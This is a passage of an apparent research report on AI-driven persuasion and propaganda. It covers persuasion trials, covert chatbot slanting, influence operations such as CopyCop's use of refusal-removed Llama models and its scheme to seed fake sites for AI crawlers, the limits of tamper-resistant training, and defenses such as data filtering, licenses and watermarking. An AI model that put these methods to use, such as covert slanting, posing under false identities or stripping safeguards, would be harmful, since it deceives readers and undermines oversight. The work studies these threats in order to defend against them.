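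Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. A propagandist therefore gains little from being accurate in a single conversation with a stranger, though false claims could still expose a fake account that many people read over a long period.

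Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to one that some steering researchers fear, in which a company secretly slants its own chatbot. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began covertly arguing against those participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government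 payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the first effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point and the second to about 21.

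Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, but only 60 percent of its participants ever saw a mention of basic income, up from about a third before the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. If the covert instruction affected only people who saw a mention, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing mention also seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

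The chatbot could persuade people when they discussed the chosen subject. In an earlier week, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either favored it or gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues used written instructions, and a political direction might work differently. It could slant the choice of facts or the tone of many answers, including those with no natural place to mention a particular policy. It would still have little political effect on a request to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet. The experiment covered one policy, which the researchers chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so the effect on a more familiar issue could be even smaller.

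### How models adapt to a reader's identity

Models also write differently when the prompt specifies the audience. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) prompted GPT-4o and two open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, to write climate and energy messages for men or women of different ages. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to express more warmth and care and use more traditional themes. These differences grew when the prompt also named a region and a theme.

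Islam scored the persuasiveness of each message from its wording:

index = (H − L) / (H + L) + (C − G) / (C + G) + 0.1 × commands

H counts verbs that present people as active, L counts verbs that present them as passive, C counts words of certainty, such as "must", and G counts words of caution, such as "might". A message with three active verbs, one passive verb, two words of certainty, no words of caution and one command scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.6. The messages for men had higher scores, but no readers were involved, and forceful wording does not necessarily persuade. In the comparison with human experts, the models used fewer intensifying words than people did and were still more persuasive.

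The audit shows that when a model tailors text to a group, the text may fit a stereotype of the group better than it fits the reader, which brings back the risk of a mismatch. A direction learned from similar text could contain the same stereotypes.

Newer models can also change their choice of sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six AI agents with a stored note that the user was a Republican. On average, the first three sources in their answers shifted to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Two OpenAI models showed the clearest shifts. A note that the user was a Democrat shifted sources to the left by a smaller amount, which was not significant compared with having no note. A model that nobody has steered may therefore still tailor its answers to an ordinary user's politics to some degree.

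### Posing as a member of the group

A source's group membership affects whether people go along with it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which other people gave an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with it 32 percent of the time when they had no group in common or in conflict, 58 percent when the others belonged to their own group, and 8 percent when the others belonged to an opposing one. These differences are far larger than those in trials of tailored messages. But participants may have agreed aloud without changing their minds, and a stranger's online profile is weaker evidence of group membership than a researcher's introduction.

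A source's apparent politics can also matter in conversations with AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party, which reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28 percent. By comparison, personalization changed the average effect in the UK experiments by about 5 percent. A propagandist may therefore benefit more from not looking like an opponent than from adapting the argument, though a neutral identity would achieve this just as well as a false in-group one.

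Whether readers think the author is human seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and labeling them as AI-written rather than human-written made no significant difference.

Matching a reader's political style is not enough to produce an in-group effect. In an experiment described in the survey of AI persuasion, a model matched its rhetoric to the reader's party, but this was not consistently more persuasive than unmatched rhetoric. An AI that instead plays a member of the rival party can reduce hostility between parties, according to *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026). But the study's main outcome was how people felt about the other party, not whether they adopted that party's policies.

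In the best-known case of AI bots with false identities, a University of Zurich team secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment became public in 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots claimed to be, among others, a Black man who disagreed with the Black Lives Matter movement, a trauma counselor and a sexual assault survivor.

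Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) describes an experiment that tested generic AI comments, comments personalized to the other user, and comments from a model fine-tuned on text the forum had approved of. It reports that personalized comments changed the other user's view 18 percent of the time, and that all three kinds did three to six times as well as human comments. The fine-tuned model did worst of the three, so writing in the community's style gave no advantage here. No user is known to have reported the bots as suspicious during the experiment.

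These results don't isolate the effect of the false identities, because the three kinds of comment differed in personalization and training, not in whether the author claimed to belong to a group. The comparison with humans is also imperfect, because many people on the forum may comment casually, while the bots wrote every comment to persuade.

For a proper test, researchers would need to assign false identities at random, which requires deceiving readers. The Reddit users had not consented, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university had warned the lead researcher. The team later abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. These objections may help explain why there is so little evidence on posing, although researchers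 could run a similar test with volunteers and tell them about the deception afterwards.

### Readers of steered text

A few researchers have shown steered text to people. Kim and colleagues had ten raters judge the political slant of steered essays. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings by 190 people of text steered toward different emotions. These ratings show that readers notice the effects of steering, but a reader can recognize a text as angry or conservative without being persuaded by it.

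Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how steering a model affected its users over time. They built a direction for relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at five strengths. In one trial, 2,028 adults in the UK talked with a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

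People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions were more attached to them. On a 100-point scale, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who talked with colder versions, and they felt 10 points more understood. Moderate steering had the strongest effect, and stronger steering made the model less appealing. Giving the model access to the user's earlier conversations did not make it more engaging or likeable, another case in which personal information added little.

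Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompting because it let them vary the behavior in small steps and because participants could not easily override it with their own instructions. Both properties could help someone running a manipulative chatbot. But a user can become attached to a chatbot without agreeing with its politics, and a direction for warmth contains no information about a country or party.

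No published trial appears to have measured whether text steered with a culture or identity direction changes readers' opinions. In steering research, AI judges gave steered stories higher marks for local detail, but persuasion trials suggest that a better fit with the audience adds little. If those trials are a good guide, even a perfect country vector would make a message only slightly more persuasive. The effect could be larger if local detail makes a false identity believable, which most of the trials did not test.

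A trial could settle much of this by measuring the opinions of people from the target group before and after they read one of four messages: generic, carefully prompted, steered, or both prompted and steered. Half of the people given each message could also be told that its author was from their country. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) used a related design for translation, in which Japanese readers compared three versions of the same emails and judged how appropriate each version was and whether they would comply with the request. If opinions varied as much as in the UK experiments, comparing two kinds of message with a margin of error of 1 point would take about 3,400 people. That would be enough to detect a 2-point advantage for steering, but detecting a 0.43-point advantage would take tens of thousands.

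## Influence operations that used open-weight models

Influence operations have to find their own readers, unlike persuasion trials, where researchers recruit them. To do so, an operation may first need hundreds of websites or accounts that look genuine. CopyCop, a Russian network that very likely runs open-weight models on its own servers, has used the models mostly for this preparation.

### CopyCop's websites

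According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the CopyCop network set up at least 200 websites in 2025, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's federal election that February. Most posed as fictitious local news outlets. At least 141 targeted French readers and 35 targeted Americans. Another site imitated a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence from Canada. The network also published its first content in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili through Truefact, an invented fact-checking organization.

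Recorded Future, a security company, considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow, operates the sites. The company assesses that his backers are a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Many researchers call the wider operation Storm-1516.

Some of the sites publish false stories that the operators prepare one at a time, often with a deepfake video or an interview with a fake whistleblower. The sites also carry large numbers of news articles that a language model has rewritten from real outlets, which makes each site look like a working newspaper. Many sites carry only rewritten news until the operators need them for a false story.

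The research group gnidaproject found in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* that the German sites mostly held the same material, which AI had reworded for each site.

Recorded Future judged CopyCop's methods "broadly unchanged" from earlier years, with marginal improvements in reach, resilience and credibility. Its new findings included self-hosted models, mirror copies of sites, and videos that resemble television news. Open weights seem to have given CopyCop a supply of filler text that no provider could cut off, but not a new kind of propaganda. The clearest benefit of using AI is probably the added languages, such as Swahili, although a hosted model could have written in those too.

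### Evidence for a refusal-removed Llama model

Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop was probably using one of two popular versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both modified to remove refusals. The evidence that CopyCop hosted its models itself is stronger than the evidence that it used either of these two.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An article on a fake American site mentioned a "knowledge cutoff of January 2023" | A language model rewrote the article | Models often misstate this date |
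| A domain linked to Dougan had a login page for a program typically used with self-hosted models | Self-hosting | Which model |
| Dougan showed French television a script that calls software for running models locally | Self-hosting | Which model |
| At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" Llama | The model family, and the removal of refusals | Which version, and whether the sites used it |
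| The two versions were the most popular of their kind | The particular models | Whether Dougan chose a popular one |

The company rates self-hosting as "very likely". It calls the use of the two models "likely" in its key findings but only says "potentially" in the detailed discussion. It describes them as versions of Llama 3.1, while *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) identifies them as versions of the earlier Llama 3.

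Icard and colleagues tested the attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Their method relies on the tendency of a language model to change AI-written text less than human-written text when someone asks it to rewrite both. They measured how much of a text survived the rewriting:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

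For example, if it takes 600 single-character edits to turn a 2,000-character article into its 1,900-character rewrite, the similarity is 1 − 600/2,000, or 0.7.

The researchers had seven models rewrite the CopyCop articles and 2,385 articles by French journalists. All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the journalists' articles, as expected if CopyCop used Llama. But so did a Mistral model and another model based on Mistral, and the difference was largest for the Mistral model. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, and a Qwen model showed no significant difference. The results are therefore consistent with CopyCop using Llama, but they don't distinguish Llama from Mistral.

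The test also does not show that the operators used a model with refusals removed, because an ordinary Llama model produced the same pattern as the two altered ones. The two sets of articles also differ in style as well as authorship, and formulaic propaganda written by a person might still need less rewriting than professional journalism.

### Instructions left in the articles

The French articles provide better evidence of how CopyCop controlled its model. Icard and colleagues used another language model to search for text left over from the generation process, and flagged 238 articles (9 percent) across 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments on the model's task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. In 81, the text included a claimed identity, such as an expert with 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English. These counts are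 approximate because the researchers did not check them against human judgments.

One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, ended with the model's complete checklist of its compliance with ten instructions. Some were general, such as to rewrite the text in French and leave out the names of other media. The political instructions were to condemn Macron and Ukraine's leaders, present Vladimir Putin favorably, and dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them.

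The operators tailored political content to France by typing a list into the prompt. The results could be clumsy. For example, one article about thefts of expensive bicycles blamed Macron's government for ignoring the problem and making a critical economic situation worse.

It is less certain that all the sites used the same list. Icard and colleagues note that the CopyCop articles had features they would expect from it. For example, 11 percent of the sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in the journalists' articles, which fits an instruction not to mention other media. But propaganda often cites few sources even without such an instruction. In an earlier set of Russian-linked articles from 2023, 35 percent had adequate sources, compared with 80 percent of mainstream articles.

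Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals may have contributed to these mistakes by making the model worse at following instructions. The model's small size could be another reason. Either way, the operators were publishing articles without reading them carefully, which a better prompt or a steering vector would not have fixed.

At the Moscow roundtable, Dougan complained that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news and called for training "from the Russian perspective". He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model on. Steering a model with a political direction might also produce a pro-Russian slant, but Dougan is known to have used or considered only prompting and fine-tuning.

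### How far the stories traveled

By September 2025, only six of the 35 American sites had carried original CopyCop stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news.

A few stories spread much further. Recorded Future measures the spread of an operation's content on the six-category Breakout Scale. CopyCop's stories regularly reached categories three and four, meaning they spread across several platforms or into mainstream media. Some earlier ones had reached category five, where prominent people repeat the claim. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, repeated one of them.

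The network also produces many separate falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, analyzed 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) that Storm-1516 was responsible for more of the claims made in 2025 than the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. This comparison does not measure how many people believed the claims.

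The successful stories depended on forged documents, staged videos and a group of pro-Russian influencers who shared them. The rewritten news made the sites look more credible, but it is unclear how much this helped, since many people would have seen a story in an influencer's post without visiting the site.

Sites with few human readers could still influence AI systems that collect text from the web. Dougan has described this as a goal, and Recorded Future warns that a chatbot might treat several CopyCop sites as independent confirmation of a claim. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency, another Russian company, proposed fake websites and copies of Wikipedia for the same purpose. When text is meant for AI systems, its volume might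 matter more than whether it sounds local.

### The 2026 leak

CopyCop was still active in 2026. In November, hackers published chats, emails and files from Dougan's computers. The German investigative outlet CORRECTIV examined the material before its release. In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, Hock (2026) reports that the material confirms funding by the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In 2022 and 2023, an associate whom earlier press reports had linked to a GRU sabotage unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake sites. Hock also reports that the campaign tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026.

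Meduza reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the same GRU unit paid for the servers and AI tools. But Dougan does not seem to have earned much. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) uses the same leak to show that by 2026 he was short of money, angry about Russian internet censorship and increasingly bothersome to the officials he had worked for.

A poorly paid freelancer was able to help fill hundreds of sites, which supports the argument in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) that small models let individuals with ordinary computers produce propaganda on a large scale. Dougan still relied on a think tank, a military agency and a network of influencers for the rest of the operation.

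### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, appears to have planned to target audiences much more precisely than CopyCop, which wrote for whole countries. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of what seemed to be GoLaxy's internal documents. He and the political scientist Brett Benson later released them through the university as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

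The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes documents setting out a GoLaxy system that would collect millions of data points from social media, build psychological profiles, and use a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to run fake personas that adapt to the people they talk to. The files list profiles of 2,000 American public figures, as well as thousands of right-wing influencers and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. According to the documents, personas were already operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States.

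There is far less evidence that the system was used. The Record identifies no account, post or conversation that investigators traced to a GoLaxy persona. The profiles suggest that the company collected information about Americans, but not that it used the information to persuade anyone. Company presentations can also describe products that are unfinished or work less well than promised.

When *The New York Times* asked GoLaxy for comment, sections of the company's website began to disappear, including one on its relationships with government. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The deletions suggest that it wanted to hide those relationships, but they don't show whether the personas worked.

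It is also unclear how far GoLaxy depended on open weights. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also offers a chat service and an API, and The Record does not say which GoLaxy used. Building a persona from a profile requires only a model that can read the profile in its prompt. If the personas work as described, they would be a test of tailoring messages to individuals, which added less than half a percentage point to persuasion in the largest experiment on the subject.

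### Operations that used ChatGPT

When an operation uses a hosted model, the provider has a record of its requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was the employees' own research.

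The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents. OpenAI placed the operation in category five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted, so a propaganda operation can spread widely with little AI-written propaganda.

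The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). It also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned in the operators' reports and found that false stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). The stories reached more people because the outlets already had audiences, which neither a prompt nor a steering vector provides.

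Monitoring can also expose parts of an operation that do not involve the provider's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned that summer. The accounts promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the institute's website, but Security Affairs explains in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that investigators found the site through AI-written social media posts. The site contained copied academic work and a ranking of countries that flattered Russia, according to the same article.

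If the operators had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen the posts or the reports to superiors. Investigators would have needed other evidence, as they did with CopyCop, which they identified from its errors, its shared servers and what its operator said. Banning accounts also has limited effect, because someone who loses an account can switch to an open-weight model. The Russian operators had already used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia.

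### Whether any operation has used steering

A search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found methods for steering but no documented use of them by an influence operation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), one of the papers found, is about how reliable steering is. The search did not cover news reports.

These cases contain no sign of steering. ChatGPT users cannot change the model's activations, so the operations that OpenAI banned could not have steered its models. CopyCop could have steered a self-hosted Llama, but the French checklist shows that the operators asked for the political line in a prompt. Steering can be combined with a prompt, but the checklist makes it less likely that they relied on a political direction for that article.

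Steering would be hard to recognize because readers and investigators see only the finished text. Investigators discovered CopyCop's instructions because the model repeated them in its output, which it could not do with a steering vector. If CopyCop had used a vector for its political slant and a prompt for everything else, the repeated instructions might have mentioned rewriting and French but not Macron or Putin.

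Leftovers of that kind, in articles with a consistent political slant, would be a reason to suspect steering but would not establish it, because a model fine-tuned on TASS articles would leave the same pattern, as would an ordinary model that rewrote slanted originals. Strong steering can also make a model repeat words or invent facts that suit the direction, but these signs are just as ambiguous because small models do both without steering. The rewriting test could not distinguish Llama from Mistral, so it is unlikely to distinguish a steered Llama from an unsteered one.

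The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used steering. Let p be the probability that an operation uses steering, as estimated before looking for reports, and let d be the probability that outsiders would detect and report it. If nobody ever reports it falsely, then

P(steering, given no report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10 percent. If outsiders would notice steering only 5 percent of the time, the lack of a report lowers the estimate to 9.5 percent. If they would notice it 80 percent of the time, the estimate falls to 2.2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the first case is probably closer to the present.

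Access to an operator's computers would provide much better evidence, and the leak from Dougan's computers may offer some. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the leak includes a simulation of the program Dougan built to spread AI-written articles in bulk. The leaked data is incomplete, and the simulation may leave out parts of the original program. But if the simulation preserves the code that calls the language model, an examiner could check whether the program only sent the model text or also changed its activations.

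## Defenses before and after release

CopyCop could run a downloaded Llama model indefinitely because Meta had no way to recall the file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering and restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Developers therefore have to build any protection into an open-weight model before release. After that, defense depends mostly on other people, such as regulators, judges, and the staff of hosting sites and social media platforms.

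### Filtering the training data

The most durable defense tested so far is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology relevant to weapons. They first checked every document against a list of keywords, which flagged about 8 percent. In the strictest version, they deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents from the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

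To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in this harder format, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

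O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as protections applied after training. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the biology material and tests they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make.

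A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. The models tested were also small by current standards and had no chat training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, so success may depend on the details.

### Knowledge that translators and impersonators share

Weapons biology is a narrow subject that most users never need, but knowledge of a culture is useful to almost everyone who belongs to it. Information about Turkish names, food, manners and political arguments can help a model adapt a health leaflet for a clinic in Izmir or write posts for a fake resident of the city. A biologist can mark a paper on making viruses more infectious as risky, but nobody can sort recipes and wedding customs into safe and dangerous ones.

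A filter strict enough to hinder impersonation would have to remove much of the text written by and about Turks. This would mostly hurt Turkish users. Veselovsky and colleagues found that models already tend to give American answers to people who write in other languages, and such a filter would make this worse.

Filtering the training data would also do little to stop a propagandist. CopyCop gave its model real news articles to rewrite, so the model did not need to remember the events. A propagandist could also retrain a filtered model on local newspapers and public posts, which anyone can collect, whereas the text needed to retrain a model in biology might be harder to get.

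Developers could filter propaganda and hate speech out of training data instead of cultural knowledge, but this may not make a model harder to misuse. Two earlier projects filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents but not for tendencies that a model can pick up from many sources. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, likewise consider filtering more promising against help with weapons than against offensive text.

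Political slant and a willingness to pose as someone else look more like propensities than factual knowledge. A model can learn to write one-sidedly from ordinary opinion columns. But the distinction between propensities and knowledge is still a hypothesis, and the filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* covered only biology.

Defenders of open models can reply that society should limit harm at the point of use, since knowledge of Turkey hurts nobody until someone uses it to deceive a reader, and a race direction hurts nobody until a lender acts on a steered decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes a similar approach to non-consensual sexual images. It bans the use of AI to make them, along with systems that are intended for this purpose or lack reasonable safeguards against it. But its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, state that the ban should not stop companies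 from developing the technical ability to generate images.

This reply is strongest when the user is an organization that a court can reach. A bank can lose its license, it keeps records, and the applicants it rejects can complain. A covert operation run from Moscow has little to fear from a European regulator, although it still has to reach readers through platforms and websites that other people control.

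### Training that makes safeguards harder to undo

A developer can also train a finished model to suppress certain content, and try to make that training difficult to reverse. One method, circuit breaking, uses a collection of harmless text and a collection of harmful text. For harmless text, the training keeps the model's activations as they were. For harmful text, it turns each activation until it is at right angles to the original. The cosine measures how closely the old activation h and the new one h' point in the same direction:

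cos(h, h') = (h · h') / (length of h × length of h')

A cosine of 1 means two activations point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. If a harmful passage produced the activation (3, 4) before training, training might change it to (4, −3). The cosine between the old and new activations is then (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. This change is meant to scramble the information that later layers would need to continue the passage.

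In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering on unmodified models. Unlike filtering, it also made models worse at using dangerous information in a prompt, and combining the two methods gave the strongest defense. But circuit breaking wore off quickly under ordinary further training, so a company adapting a model for honest purposes could remove the protection by accident.

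According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but independent tests suggest a limit of several hundred fine-tuning steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats this lower estimate. More durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

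Circuit breaking is poorly suited to preventing impersonation because it needs harmful text that differs from harmless text. A post in which a Turkish student complains about exams could come from a novel, a language course or a fake account. If the same post is in both the harmful and harmless training sets, training has to keep the cosine similarity between the model's original and new representations of the post at 1 and also reduce it to 0.

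Tamper-resistant training might be more useful for preserving refusals. Lin and colleagues tested models on prompts about political campaigning that developers' policies prohibit. Models without safeguards answered 81 percent of them, compared with 22 percent for models with safeguards. For prompts involving hate, insults or violence, the figures were 53 and 19 percent. Refusals that survived modification could block some of these requests. They would not affect ordinary one-sided articles, which most models will write, or steering, which needs no written request. Propagandists could also keep using older models that lack this protection.

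### Testing steered behavior before release

Tse and colleagues include steering among the changes a developer should test on a model before publishing it. Few developers report such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from harmful fine-tuning done before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Those tests concerned biology and cyberattacks, but the broader framework that Tse and colleagues adapt also treats large-scale persuasion and manipulation as a possible reason to withhold a model.

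A test for identity and culture directions could measure what steering adds to prompting:

added capability = score with the best vector − score with the best prompt

In the ratings that Bas and Novak collected, steering scored 2.9 points higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9) but 21.6 points lower for persona archetypes, such as a religious person (67.1 versus 88.7). A developer with results like these would have little reason to withhold a model because of steering, although the model might still be dangerous because of what people can do with prompts.

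For loans and hiring, a developer could submit matched applications and measure how much a race vector changes the approval rates. Comparing the vector with random ones of the same length would add a control that the mortgage experiments lacked.

Any test of this kind gives only a minimum estimate of the risk, because someone may find a better vector after release and no developer can try every combination of country, group and topic. A bad result also has no obvious remedy, since removing the direction for Turkey would make the model worse at answering questions about Turkey.

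The developer can, however, publish the result or release the model in stages. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights last. A staged release can reveal misuse the developer did not expect. But API customers normally can't steer a model, so a developer who wants to learn about steering would have to give outside testers access to the activations.

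### License terms

Once the weights are public, a license is the developer's most direct way of restricting their use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found a named license for 85 percent of the models but a reference to an acceptable-use policy for only 21 percent. Permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which don't restrict what a model is used for, covered 61 percent.

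Even where a policy exists, it may not be binding. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19 percent of the sample, but the models' pages do not mention it. Most of the models also have a permissive license that allows what the policy forbids. Chae and colleagues add that American courts often refuse to enforce terms that users were never clearly shown. Copyright, the legal basis of most such licenses, may not protect model weights at all, because it requires a human author.

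Meta's license for Llama 3 includes a policy that prohibits disinformation and discrimination in employment and credit, so both CopyCop and a dishonest lender would violate it. A breach of contract is a minor concern for a network backed by Russian military intelligence, but a bank might take it seriously. Not all businesses take license terms seriously. Lin and colleagues traced 98 models without safeguards to commercial and other web applications, and 25 of those models had licenses that did not allow such use.

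### Moderation by hosting sites

Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models as the main place where oversight is still possible after release. So far, the sites have used this oversight cautiously. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues judged to lack safeguards, Hugging Face had flagged 1,916, or 16.5 percent, as unsuitable for some audiences. People can still download flagged models. According to Lin and colleagues, the site's moderators can delete material but depend on users to report it.

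The count includes base models that never had safeguards, and a site may reasonably decide that those don't need a warning. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that moderators overlooked the other 83.5 percent. A stricter site would also have to decide what to do about models that security researchers use.

Deleting a model from one site has a limited effect if others have copied it. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other hosting sites. Most were on OpenCSG (2,473) or ModelScope (1,670). OpenCSG and WiseModel, another of the five sites, promised to use the findings to improve their services.

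Copying is also a normal part of how people distribute open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that organizations that compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models have become an important layer of the market. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, one such group accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own account. Tse and colleagues report that modified versions often appear without the original model's conditions of use.

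Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help a site find renamed copies of a model it has removed. This would not help with steering, because a steering vector does not change the weights. A moderator who found a vector would see a short list of numbers. Even if the vector had an honest label, such as "Turkish values", a translation company or a propagandist could use it.

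### Detecting AI text

Text can carry a hidden mark that identifies it as the work of a model. In one common scheme, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favored halves. If g of n tokens do, the score is

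z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

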